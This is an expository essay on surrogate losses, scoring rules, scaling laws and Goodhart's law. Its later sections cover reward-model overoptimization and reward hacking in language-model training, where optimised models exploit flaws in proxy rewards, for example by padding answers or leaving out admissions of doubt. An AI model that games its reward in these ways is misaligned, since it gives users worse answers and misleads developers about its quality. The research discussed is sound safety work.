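The best verdict is "spam" if η is above ½ and "legitimate" if it is below. A loss is classification-calibrated if, for every η other than ½, scores that are zero or have the wrong sign can't bring the average loss down to its minimum. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a convex loss has this property exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there.

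The slope of the average loss at a score of zero is (2η − 1)φ′(0). Suppose φ′(0) is negative. If η is above ½, the slope is negative, so raising the score slightly above zero lowers the loss. Because the loss is convex, its minimum must then be at a positive score. If η is below ½, the slope is positive and the minimum must be at a negative score.

Their example of a loss that fails is convex and always decreasing. It equals *e*<sup>−2α</sup> for negative margins and *e*<sup>−α</sup> for positive ones, so its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero. For any share of spam between a third and two thirds, the average loss is lowest at a score of exactly zero. A perfectly trained filter would therefore give the same score to emails with a 40 per cent chance of being spam and emails with a 60 per cent chance, and would have to give one of the two groups the less likely label.

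### What an excess of 0.02 guarantees

Even the best possible filter makes some errors if identical-looking emails can have different labels. Let *R*(*f*) be a filter's error rate and *R*\* the lowest error rate that any filter could have. Let *R*<sub>φ</sub>(*f*) and *R*<sub>φ</sub>\* be the corresponding average losses. Bartlett and colleagues proved that

$$\psi\big(R(f)-R^*\big)\le R_\varphi(f)-R_\varphi^*,$$

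where ψ is a function that depends only on the choice of loss. A correlation holds in a particular population, but this bound holds in all of them. If a filter's average loss is 0.02 above the minimum, the bound limits its excess errors as follows:

| Loss | ψ(θ) | Largest possible excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ | 0.02 |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.20 |

The group of emails that is 60 per cent spam shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a filter scores them all just below zero and lets them through. It misclassifies 60 per cent of them, when the lowest possible is 40 per cent, so its excess error is 0.20. Its exponential loss on them is about 1, and the lowest possible is 2√(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.98, so the excess loss is only 0.02. Its hinge loss is also about 1, but the lowest possible is 0.8, so the excess is 0.20.

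This doesn't make hinge loss the better choice in general. Bartlett and colleagues also showed that the bound for exponential loss becomes tighter when few cases are close to fifty-fifty. Under the same condition, they showed that strictly convex losses, which include exponential loss but not hinge loss, can approach their minimum faster as the amount of data grows.

A cruder guarantee, which *Deep learning* (2021) calls naive, is that the error rate can't exceed the average loss if the surrogate loss is never smaller than the error count. For the emails that are 60 per cent spam, a developer who uses exponential loss learns only that the error rate is at most 98 per cent.

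### Scores for honest forecasts

People often want a probability from a model and not just a verdict. A scoring rule gives a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting exactly the probability she believes. The Brier score is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the forecaster believes the probability is *q*, she expects a score of

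$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of rain. She expects a score of 0.21 if she says 70 per cent, 0.25 if she says 50, and 0.30 if she says 100. If her employer scored her by the plain distance between *p* and *y*, she would expect 0.42 for an honest answer and 0.30 for claiming to be certain, so she would do better to exaggerate.

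A strictly proper score guarantees only that the true probabilities score best. If neither of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, the one with the better score may be less useful. Suppose there are floods on 2 days out of 100, and a dam operator opens the gates whenever the forecast chance of a flood is 10 per cent or more. Anna says 2 per cent every day. Ben says 20 per cent on 20 days, including both flood days, and zero on the rest. Anna's average Brier score is slightly better, at 0.0196 to Ben's 0.0200. But her forecast never reaches 10 per cent, so an operator who relied on it would never open the gates, while one who relied on Ben's would open them before both floods.

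### A filter with one dial

The calibration theorem assumes that the classifier can be any function, that the averages are taken over the population on which people will use the classifier, and that the labels define what those people want.

Real classifiers come from a limited class of models, and the best one in that class for the surrogate may be a bad one for the target. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) points out that results based on reaching the best possible classifier require a class that is very rich or happens to contain the surrogate's optimum. *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (2016) notes that no comparably elegant bounds exist when the best classifier is outside the class.

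For example, suppose a spam filter blocks any email with a positive score, the score is *w* times the number of links, and training can change only *w*. Ninety per cent of emails are spam with one link, and the other 10 per cent are legitimate newsletters with twenty links. The filter is wrong 10 per cent of the time if *w* is positive, because it blocks everything, and 90 per cent of the time if *w* is negative, because it blocks nothing. Hinge loss is lowest at *w* = −0.05, where it averages 0.945, so training produces the filter that is wrong 90 per cent of the time. This happens because hinge loss, unlike an error count, grows with the size of a mistake, and any positive *w* gives the newsletters a score twenty times larger than the spam's.

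The theorem still holds here, but it doesn't help. A filter that could score one-link and twenty-link emails separately would have no loss and no errors, so the excess loss is 0.945, and the bound correctly allows an excess error of 0.9.

The labels can also differ from what people want. If doctors have often missed a disease in women, a classifier with the lowest possible error rate on their recorded diagnoses will miss it too. (The same goes for a reward model trained on people's verdicts.)

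### Equal scores, different models

Large neural networks can represent far more functions than the filter with one dial, so the form of the model limits them less. But they can also fit the same data in many different ways. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) calls a training procedure "underspecified" if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the training conditions. These models may behave differently under other conditions.

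One of their examples is a simple epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a rate that depends on the difference between how fast people infect others and how fast they recover. Suppose cases grow by about 20 per cent a day. Each infected person might infect 0.3 others a day and stay infectious for ten days on average, or infect 0.4 a day and stay infectious for five. Both versions fit the early data equally well, so fitting that data more carefully won't show which is right. But by the standard equations, about 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak in the first version and about 15 per cent in the second.

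D'Amour and colleagues first reported the same problem in trained networks in 2020. They trained one image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the parameters' starting values and the order of the examples. The 50 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on stress tests, such as distorted versions of the photographs. Models that diagnosed eye disease from retinal photographs differed on pictures from a type of camera that wasn't in the training data, and models that identified skin conditions differed in accuracy on particular skin types. A developer who kept the model with the best test score would have been choosing almost at random among these behaviours.

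Later work has found large effects of this kind in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech model with 460 hours of clear English recordings, using six different random seeds. On new recordings from the same source, the share of words the six versions got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, it differed by 8.57 points, and the version that did best on the first test did worst on this one. A larger model with three seeds showed the same pattern, with spreads of 0.06 and 2.66 points.

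The choice of seed also changed the model's error rates for different groups. Black speakers had the highest error rate in one dataset, and that rate varied by 4.68 points across the six versions of the model. The usual margin of error for a single version, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. Someone who tested only one version would therefore have been too confident about the method's error rate for these speakers.

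When Ginjala and colleagues used 960 hours of recordings, including less clear ones, most of the differences between seeds shrank. But on their main measure of fairness, going from 100 to 460 hours of clear recordings had made the differences larger, which suggests that variety matters as well as quantity. All six versions started from the same trained model, so models trained from scratch may differ more than these results show. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) created *PolyPythias* to study such differences in language models, with nine new training runs at each of five model sizes.

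### Does a better predictor of text do better on tasks?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. The pretraining loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is a strictly proper scoring rule, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token comes next in such text. But developers want a model that can answer questions and write programs, and success at those tasks isn't defined on the training text. No theorem connects the loss to success at those tasks, so researchers need evidence to tell how they are related.

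The loss itself is fairly predictable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the common formula

$$L(p,d)=\epsilon+\frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}}+\frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}},$$

where *p* is now the number of parameters, *d* is the amount of text, and researchers estimate the other numbers from small models. They found that even models with 4 million parameters follow such a law, but only if researchers try enough training settings. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size they could not recover the law, and with 256 they could estimate it accurately.

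Performance on tasks is less regular. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them (39 per cent), performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, it either got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied noisily or showed no trend.

A lower loss still helped in some of the other 61 per cent of cases. In a task where performance jumps, models with a low enough loss do much better, although nobody could have predicted the jump from smaller models. The 39 per cent figure also depends on how researchers set up the tests. Commonsense QA, a set of multiple-choice questions, showed an irregular pattern in the earlier study but a clean one in another study that offered a different number of answers. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to show no trend in the second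 of these studies because the models tested there covered too narrow a range of losses.

The choice of text for measuring the loss can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a question-answering task called CoQA. The RedPajama models seemed to do better at a given loss when they measured the loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed to do better when they measured it on computer code.

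One reason for the irregularity may be that the loss is an average. Suppose a new model's loss falls by 0.02 on 95 per cent of tokens but rises by 0.10 on the 5 per cent that are digits. Its average loss falls by 0.014, but it may well have become worse at arithmetic. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict a language model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and the probabilities it assigns to individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. The usual curves that convert average loss into accuracy were off by 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave the curves the true future loss.

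This comparison is slightly biased against the loss, because the network was also given the model's results so far on each task. A better test compares versions of the network that all had those results. The version given individual token probabilities did best. On eight of the ten benchmarks that Hu and colleagues list separately, the version given the average loss did worse than one given no information about the loss.

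### The case for predictability

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that task performance is predictable if researchers leave out the loss. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. With a fixed ratio of training text to parameters, they found that accuracy *Q* on a benchmark follows

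$$-\log Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

where *C* is the amount of computation used in training, and *A* and α are constants for that benchmark. (For multiple-choice tests, they first adjust *Q* for guessing.) For instance, if α is 0.2 and a model gets half the questions right, a model with ten times the computation should get about 65 per cent right. After fitting the formula to smaller models, they predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much computation. Over 12 benchmarks the predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on the worst one, GSM8K.

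This is good evidence that many popular benchmarks are predictable, but it contradicts the 39 per cent less directly than it seems to. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, so it can't predict a jump on a task where every small model still scores at chance. And because they predict accuracy from computation, their results don't show that the loss is a good proxy. More computation could lower the loss and raise accuracy separately, in which case lowering the loss in some other way might not raise accuracy.

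There is some evidence against that last worry. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that the relation between a model's pretraining loss and its loss on tasks depends mainly on the training text. Lourie and colleagues (2026) take this work to mean that models trained on the same text with the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, design or training settings. They assume this in their method for small experiments and don't test it again.

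Even if equal losses do mean equal abilities, a lower loss need not mean greater ability at every task. On a task where performance first rises and then falls as loss falls, two models with different losses can do equally well. A developer choosing between two model designs trained on the same text can therefore use loss to narrow the choice, as long as she knows from earlier models how performance on the tasks she cares about changes with loss. If she is choosing between two training texts, she will have to test the models on those tasks.

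## What happens to a proxy when it is optimised?

A developer who uses pretraining loss to help choose between two model designs is comparing only two candidates, while training compares an enormous number of possible behaviours and keeps moving towards those that score higher. Long before anyone trained a language model, economists and social scientists had noticed that a number can stop being informative when people try hard to change it.

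Economists had found fairly stable relations between the amount of money in circulation and quantities such as income and interest rates, and governments hoped to steer the economy by controlling the money supply. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, warned that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019).

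The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the same decade as Goodhart. Campbell's law says that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. This goes further than Goodhart's claim because it includes damage to the activity itself. For example, drilling for an exam may make pupils learn less, as well as making their marks worse evidence of what they have learned.

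The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities. Her sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but it leaves out his qualifier "tend to". It also doesn't distinguish between whether a measure is good evidence and whether it is worth pursuing. A proxy can become worse evidence of an outcome while pursuing it still produces more of that outcome.

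### Height and basketball

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the ways a proxy can fail into four mechanisms. Garrabrant has illustrated all of them with basketball, where taller people tend to play better.

*Regressional* failure requires only an imperfect correlation between the proxy and the goal. If a coach picks players by height alone, the tallest candidate is probably not the best player, and probably plays worse than his height suggests. *Embedded Agency* considers this the easiest kind of failure to handle, because the coach can use Bayes' theorem to lower his expectations by the right amount.

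*Extremal* failure happens when the relation between the proxy and the intended outcome changes outside the usual range. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. A coach who had measured only people of ordinary height could not have learned from his data, however much he had, that extreme height can make walking difficult.

Someone who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball to grow taller makes a causal mistake. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that the proxy and the goal are related, but changing one may not affect the other. The surrogate paradox in medicine is a particularly bad case.

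*Adversarial* failure requires other people with their own aims. Once the coach announces that he selects by height, candidates have a reason to lie about how tall they are.

### A bonus for one task out of two

People can also undermine a metric through honest work. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed this in 1991 with a model of an agent who has several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure.

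Suppose a teacher will happily work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary, divided between drilling exam questions and teaching pupils to think. She finds the two tasks equally tiring and doesn't mind which she does. Suppose also that her pupils' learning equals √(hours of drilling × hours of teaching them to think). On a fixed salary she splits her time evenly, as the school asks, so learning is √(20 × 20), or 20. The school then adds a small bonus for exam marks, which depend only on drilling. Because only drilling earns the bonus, she moves all her hours to it and perhaps works five more. Marks more than double, and learning falls to √(45 × 0), or zero.

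In this model it is best to pay no bonus, even if the exam measures the effect of drilling perfectly. Holmström and Milgrom suggested this is one reason so many employers pay fixed salaries. The result depends on the tasks competing for the same effort. If drilling didn't make it harder for the teacher to teach thinking, the bonus would lead her to drill more without changing her other lessons. Real teachers care about their pupils, so the collapse to zero is an exaggeration.

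In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare the designer of an AI system to an employer with this problem. A chatbot's answers have limited room, just as an employee's week has limited hours. If the reward depends only on confidence and detail, a sentence admitting doubt takes up space that would earn more reward if filled with detail.

### The best of a thousand

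Selection is the simplest example of what optimisation does to a proxy. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 answers to a question, and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score U. The quality V of the answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is U = V + X, where X is an independent error with the same distribution.

The standard deviation of U is then √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 4.58. To find how much of that is quality, we can use

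$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=u\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}=\frac{u}{2}.$$

The winner's quality is therefore about 2.29 on average, less than the 4.58 a developer might have expected. But an answer picked at random would have an average quality of 0, and even selecting on V directly would give an average of only 3.24. Selecting from a million answers would raise the winner's average quality to about 3.4. A noisier proxy gives a smaller gain. If the errors had three times the standard deviation, quality would make up only a tenth of the winning score, or about 1.0, which is still better than picking at random.

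U does become a worse measure of V among the selected answers. Its correlation with V is 0.71 across all the answers but about 0.30 among the top 1 per cent by score, because those answers all have similar scores. The same thing happened with the fuel gauges of the rental cars that customers had returned nearly full. So Strathern's sentence is true of this case, but the developer was still right to choose by U.

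### One faulty score in a thousand

This favourable result depends on large errors being extremely rare, as they are in a normal distribution. Suppose instead that one answer in a thousand triggers a fault in the proxy that adds an enormous bonus to the answer's score. The bonus varies widely in size and is unrelated to quality. If any candidates trigger the fault, the one with the biggest bonus wins, and its quality is 0 on average.

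| Number of answers | Winner's quality, no faults | Winner's quality, one fault in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The fault does little damage when the developer chooses from a hundred answers, but when she chooses from ten thousand, her choice is about as good as a random one. If she had tested the proxy beforehand on 200 random answers, she would have had an 82 per cent chance of seeing no faulty score.

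Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Suppose that the error X is independent of V and has a heavy tail (strictly, they need a slightly stronger condition), and that V has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail. Then as the developer raises the score an answer needs to pass, the average quality of passing answers returns to that of an ordinary answer. If instead the chance of a large error shrinks fast enough, as in a normal distribution, and V has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

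Suppose a proxy score is the sum of quality and error. If both are normally distributed, a very high score most likely comes from both being fairly high, but if the errors are heavy-tailed, it most likely comes from a single huge error and ordinary quality.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work through several combinations. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. (A power law is a common heavy-tailed distribution.)

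| Target V | Error | What extreme selection does |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | V keeps rising, though its correlation with U slowly falls to zero |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | V rises and then stops |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | V rises and then falls back to its ordinary average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | U becomes an excellent guide to V |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | U and V become negatively correlated |

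"Harmful" in the third row means worse than stopping earlier, because further optimisation loses the earlier gains and returns V to the level random choice would give. V can fall below that level when the error depends on the target, as in an example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang. The average error in their example is zero at every level of V, but huge errors are most common where V is worst. Extreme selection therefore picks the worst cases, and average V falls without limit.

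They also calculate how strict a selector can safely be. For a correlation of 0.99 between U and V, with a bounded target and heavy-tailed errors, their rule of thumb is to select no more strictly than the best 14 per cent. If the target and the errors are both normally distributed, their rough formula allows selection as strict as one candidate in about 50 billion at the same correlation. The correlation alone is therefore almost no help in deciding how far to optimise.

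Thin-tailed errors aren't enough to make a proxy safe to optimise either. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that scores unusually good and unusually bad answers exactly right but makes normally distributed errors, averaging zero, on ordinary ones. The highest scores go to ordinary answers with large positive errors, so in the limit, selecting for higher scores again gains nothing.

### The gold reward model

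In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect with reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking how quality changed would have required a great many human judgements, so they used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, instead of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. While they optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, they could check the gold score at any time.

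They optimised the proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one, as in the example with a thousand answers. The other method, reinforcement learning, changes the language model itself.

To measure how far either method had moved from the original policy π₀, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

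The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is under the new policy than under the original. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. For best-of-*n* sampling it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10.0 for the best of 60,000.

Writing *d* for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gold score followed

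$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

where α and β depend on the method and the reward model. In both formulas α gives the early improvement and β the later decline. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak, which is at *d* = α/2β for best-of-*n* and *d* = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup> for reinforcement learning. For instance, if α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best-of-*n* score would peak at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. At *d* = 5 the whole gain would be gone. The proxy's own score gives no warning, because it continues to rise past the peak.

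Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also found that larger reward models had a smaller β. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

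If the proxy's errors had been independent and normally distributed, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score. Its fall must therefore have another cause. The researchers suspected extremal failure, because the optimised answers no longer resembled those the proxy was trained on. They didn't expect adversarial failure from language models as weak as these, which were from the GPT-3 series, and warned that the curves might not hold for models capable of it.

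The curves also leave out how far the gold model differs from people's judgements, and how far those judgements differ from real quality.

### Does a penalty for moving away help?

Developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, hoping to keep the language model close to answers that the reward model can score accurately. In the 2022 experiments, this penalty worked like stopping training early. At any divergence, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it, although this result may have depended on the training settings.

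Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty can fail completely when rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model gives a certain answer once in a million times, and a fault in the reward model gives that answer a score of 10,000. A new policy that gives the answer once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average reward by about 10. Its KL divergence from the original model is only 0.006, a thousandth of the divergence for best-of-1,000 sampling. Rarer answers with still higher scores would allow the same gain with even less divergence. In general, if the reward has a heavy tail under the original policy, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a divergence as small as you like, even though its answers may be no better than before.

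The theorem concerns which policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 answers from an ordinary chatbot looked roughly normal. They then searched for word sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would have required a divergence of about 13, and this would have raised the average reward by about 0.02. They couldn't search every possible sequence, so a worse fault might exist.

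If real reward models have thin-tailed errors, the fall in the 2022 gold scores needs another explanation, because gold scores should not fall when errors are both thin-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors depend on quality, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. Padding, for example, can raise a reward model's score and annoy the reader.

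### More comparisons and more caution

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

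Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can optimise with a given number of comparisons. In their mathematical model the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

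where *p* is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the question. The part with *M* has a simple explanation. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. She can do no better than to pick the best of those 2*M*, and the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. If every answer is relevant, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling from 4.2 standard deviations to only 5.2. A divergence much above ln(*pM*) can't gain anything more, and may lose something.

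Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller proxies and up to 300,000 comparisons. As predicted, the peak gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of *M*. This curve accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation between models when the labels had no noise, and fitted somewhat less well when noise reversed a third of them. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than the slow growth. The study used no human labels and only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so its results don't show what happens when training changes the model.

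Other researchers have tried discounting proxy scores that may be unreliable. One method trains several reward models and accepts a high score only if they agree. Another, called pessimism, lowers an answer's score when there is little evidence about similar answers. Audrey Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that a pessimistic version of best-of-*n* need not get worse as *n* grows. However, reward models trained on the same comparisons can make the same mistake. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

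Developers can also collect new comparisons as the language model changes and retrain the reward model on them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* calculates that dividing the same total distance *d* into *k* such rounds would add β*d* ln *k* to the final gold score. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which nobody had checked.

### Is the law stated too strongly?

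Optimising a proxy can keep improving the intended outcome, although Strathern's wording suggests that it always ruins the proxy. Selecting on a proxy with normally distributed errors keeps improving the target. When the target has a heavier tail than the error, optimisation remains useful even at the extreme, a case that *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls benign. A sufficiently flexible spam filter trained on a calibrated surrogate loss makes the fewest possible errors when that loss reaches its minimum. Even in the 2022 experiments, the intended outcome improved before it peaked, and a developer who did not optimise at all would have missed that improvement.

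In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) take nearly the opposite view, arguing that the strong form of the law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Nobody can write down what people want as a formula, so nobody can know how a proxy's errors are distributed, and those errors can grow in any of the many directions the proxy leaves unconstrained. Since developers can't know in advance where a proxy will fail, they conclude that optimisation must have a principled limit.

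Nobody can calculate the breaking point beforehand. But not knowing whether the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed is no evidence that they are, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested are mild evidence that they are not. Developers can also rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, though a cap would understate the results of a trading system whose real profits are sometimes enormous. They can find the peak without a formula for V by collecting fresh human judgements during training and stopping when those judgements get worse.

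That only works if people can recognise a worse answer and undo the damage. Maier and colleagues' argument is much stronger for tasks that people can't judge and for systems whose first serious failure would be irreversible.

### When is a proxy unhackable?

A designer might look for a proxy that is safe at any level of optimisation. In a 2022 paper, Joar Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy that raises the expected proxy reward lowers the expected true reward. Almost no proxy meets this definition if the system may use any policy, including random mixtures of actions. The proxy has to rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards treats every policy as equally good.

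For example, suppose an hour a robot spends cleaning the kitchen is really worth 2 points and an hour cleaning the hall is worth 1, but the proxy gives 1.5 points for the kitchen and 1 for the hall.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours in the kitchen | 6 | 8 |
| 7 hours in the hall | 7 | 7 |
| 8 hours in the kitchen | 12 | 16 |

A proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the system does each thing. If the proxy and the true reward use different weights, there is nearly always a change in behaviour that raises one and lowers the other.

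In an eight-hour shift, however, spending all eight hours in the kitchen is the best policy by both the proxy and the true reward, so training that reached the optimum would give the designer what she wanted. The theorem therefore sets a very high standard, and training on a proxy that fails it won't necessarily do harm. The result also changes if the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, because unhackable pairs of different, non-trivial rewards then always exist.

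### A guarantee close to home

Laidlaw and colleagues, who require a proxy to correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, look for a guarantee that holds near that policy. They count it as reward hacking when optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference. Let *r* be the correlation, and let *G<sub>U</sub>* and *G<sub>V</sub>* be the gains in proxy and true reward over the reference, each in standard deviations. Then

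$$G_V\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\Big(G_U-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is another measure of distance from the reference policy. It squares the proportion by which the new policy does each thing more or less often than the reference policy, then averages these squares over the reference policy's behaviour.

The bound comes from splitting the proxy into a part that follows the true reward, with weight *r*, and an unrelated part, with weight √(1 − *r*²). A policy at a distance of χ² can't raise any quantity by more than √χ² standard deviations. So even if all the new policy's movement goes into the unrelated part, that part can add at most √((1 − *r*²)χ²) to the proxy's gain. Any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

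Suppose the reference policy's proxy scores are normally distributed, the correlation is 0.9, and the new policy keeps only the top-scoring fraction p of the answers. The divergence is then 1/p − 1.

| Share kept | χ² | Gain in proxy | Guaranteed gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Best fifth | 4 | 1.40 | 0.59 |
| Best tenth | 9 | 1.76 | 0.50 |
| Best hundredth | 99 | 2.67 | None |

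As selection gets stricter, the guaranteed gain first grows and then disappears, though quality does not necessarily fall. With independent normal errors, the best hundredth would have a true gain of 2.40. The bound is lower because it has to cover every way in which two quantities can have a correlation of 0.9, including very unfavourable ones. With the correlation of 0.71 from the best-of-a-thousand example, it guarantees a gain of 0.13 for the best half and nothing for the best fifth.

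If the new policy does something that the reference policy never does, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee. The bound is therefore of little use to a developer who hopes for new behaviour. In tasks with many steps, the distance has to cover the situations the policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. Kwa and colleagues report that Laidlaw and colleagues found that a penalty on actions alone can fail. A small change in one action can greatly change the situations that follow, as when a driver turns the wheel slightly differently and ends up in a ditch.

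### How many bits does a safe objective need?

Marklund and colleagues consider an agent with no such restriction. It knows its environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest proxy reward. The designer fixes the proxy in advance, and the reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. An agent that acts without any information, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, is useless but does little damage. A very capable agent that pursues an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world to suit it. They expect the second to be far worse than the first, and call the result catastrophic if the true value falls below a threshold *V*† somewhere between the two. Their main theorem says that to stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

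$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\varepsilon)\big)$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here ε is a number slightly above the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, and *p*<sub>att</sub> is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. Bern(*q*) is a coin that lands heads with probability *q*. A proxy that describes one safe outcome is no help if the agent can't reach it, so the designer has to describe about 1/*p*<sub>att</sub> of them.

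Suppose *V*† is 0.5, ε is 0.001 and *p*<sub>att</sub> is one in a million. The divergence is then about 4 bits, and the proxy needs about 4 million bits. A human comparison supplies at most one bit, so the proxy needs at least 4 million comparisons, which is expensive but possible. Marklund and colleagues get a far larger requirement, millions or billions of terabytes, because they define an outcome as a complete record of everything the agent will observe. Almost every such record is worthless, which makes ε extremely small, and no agent could reproduce any particular record.

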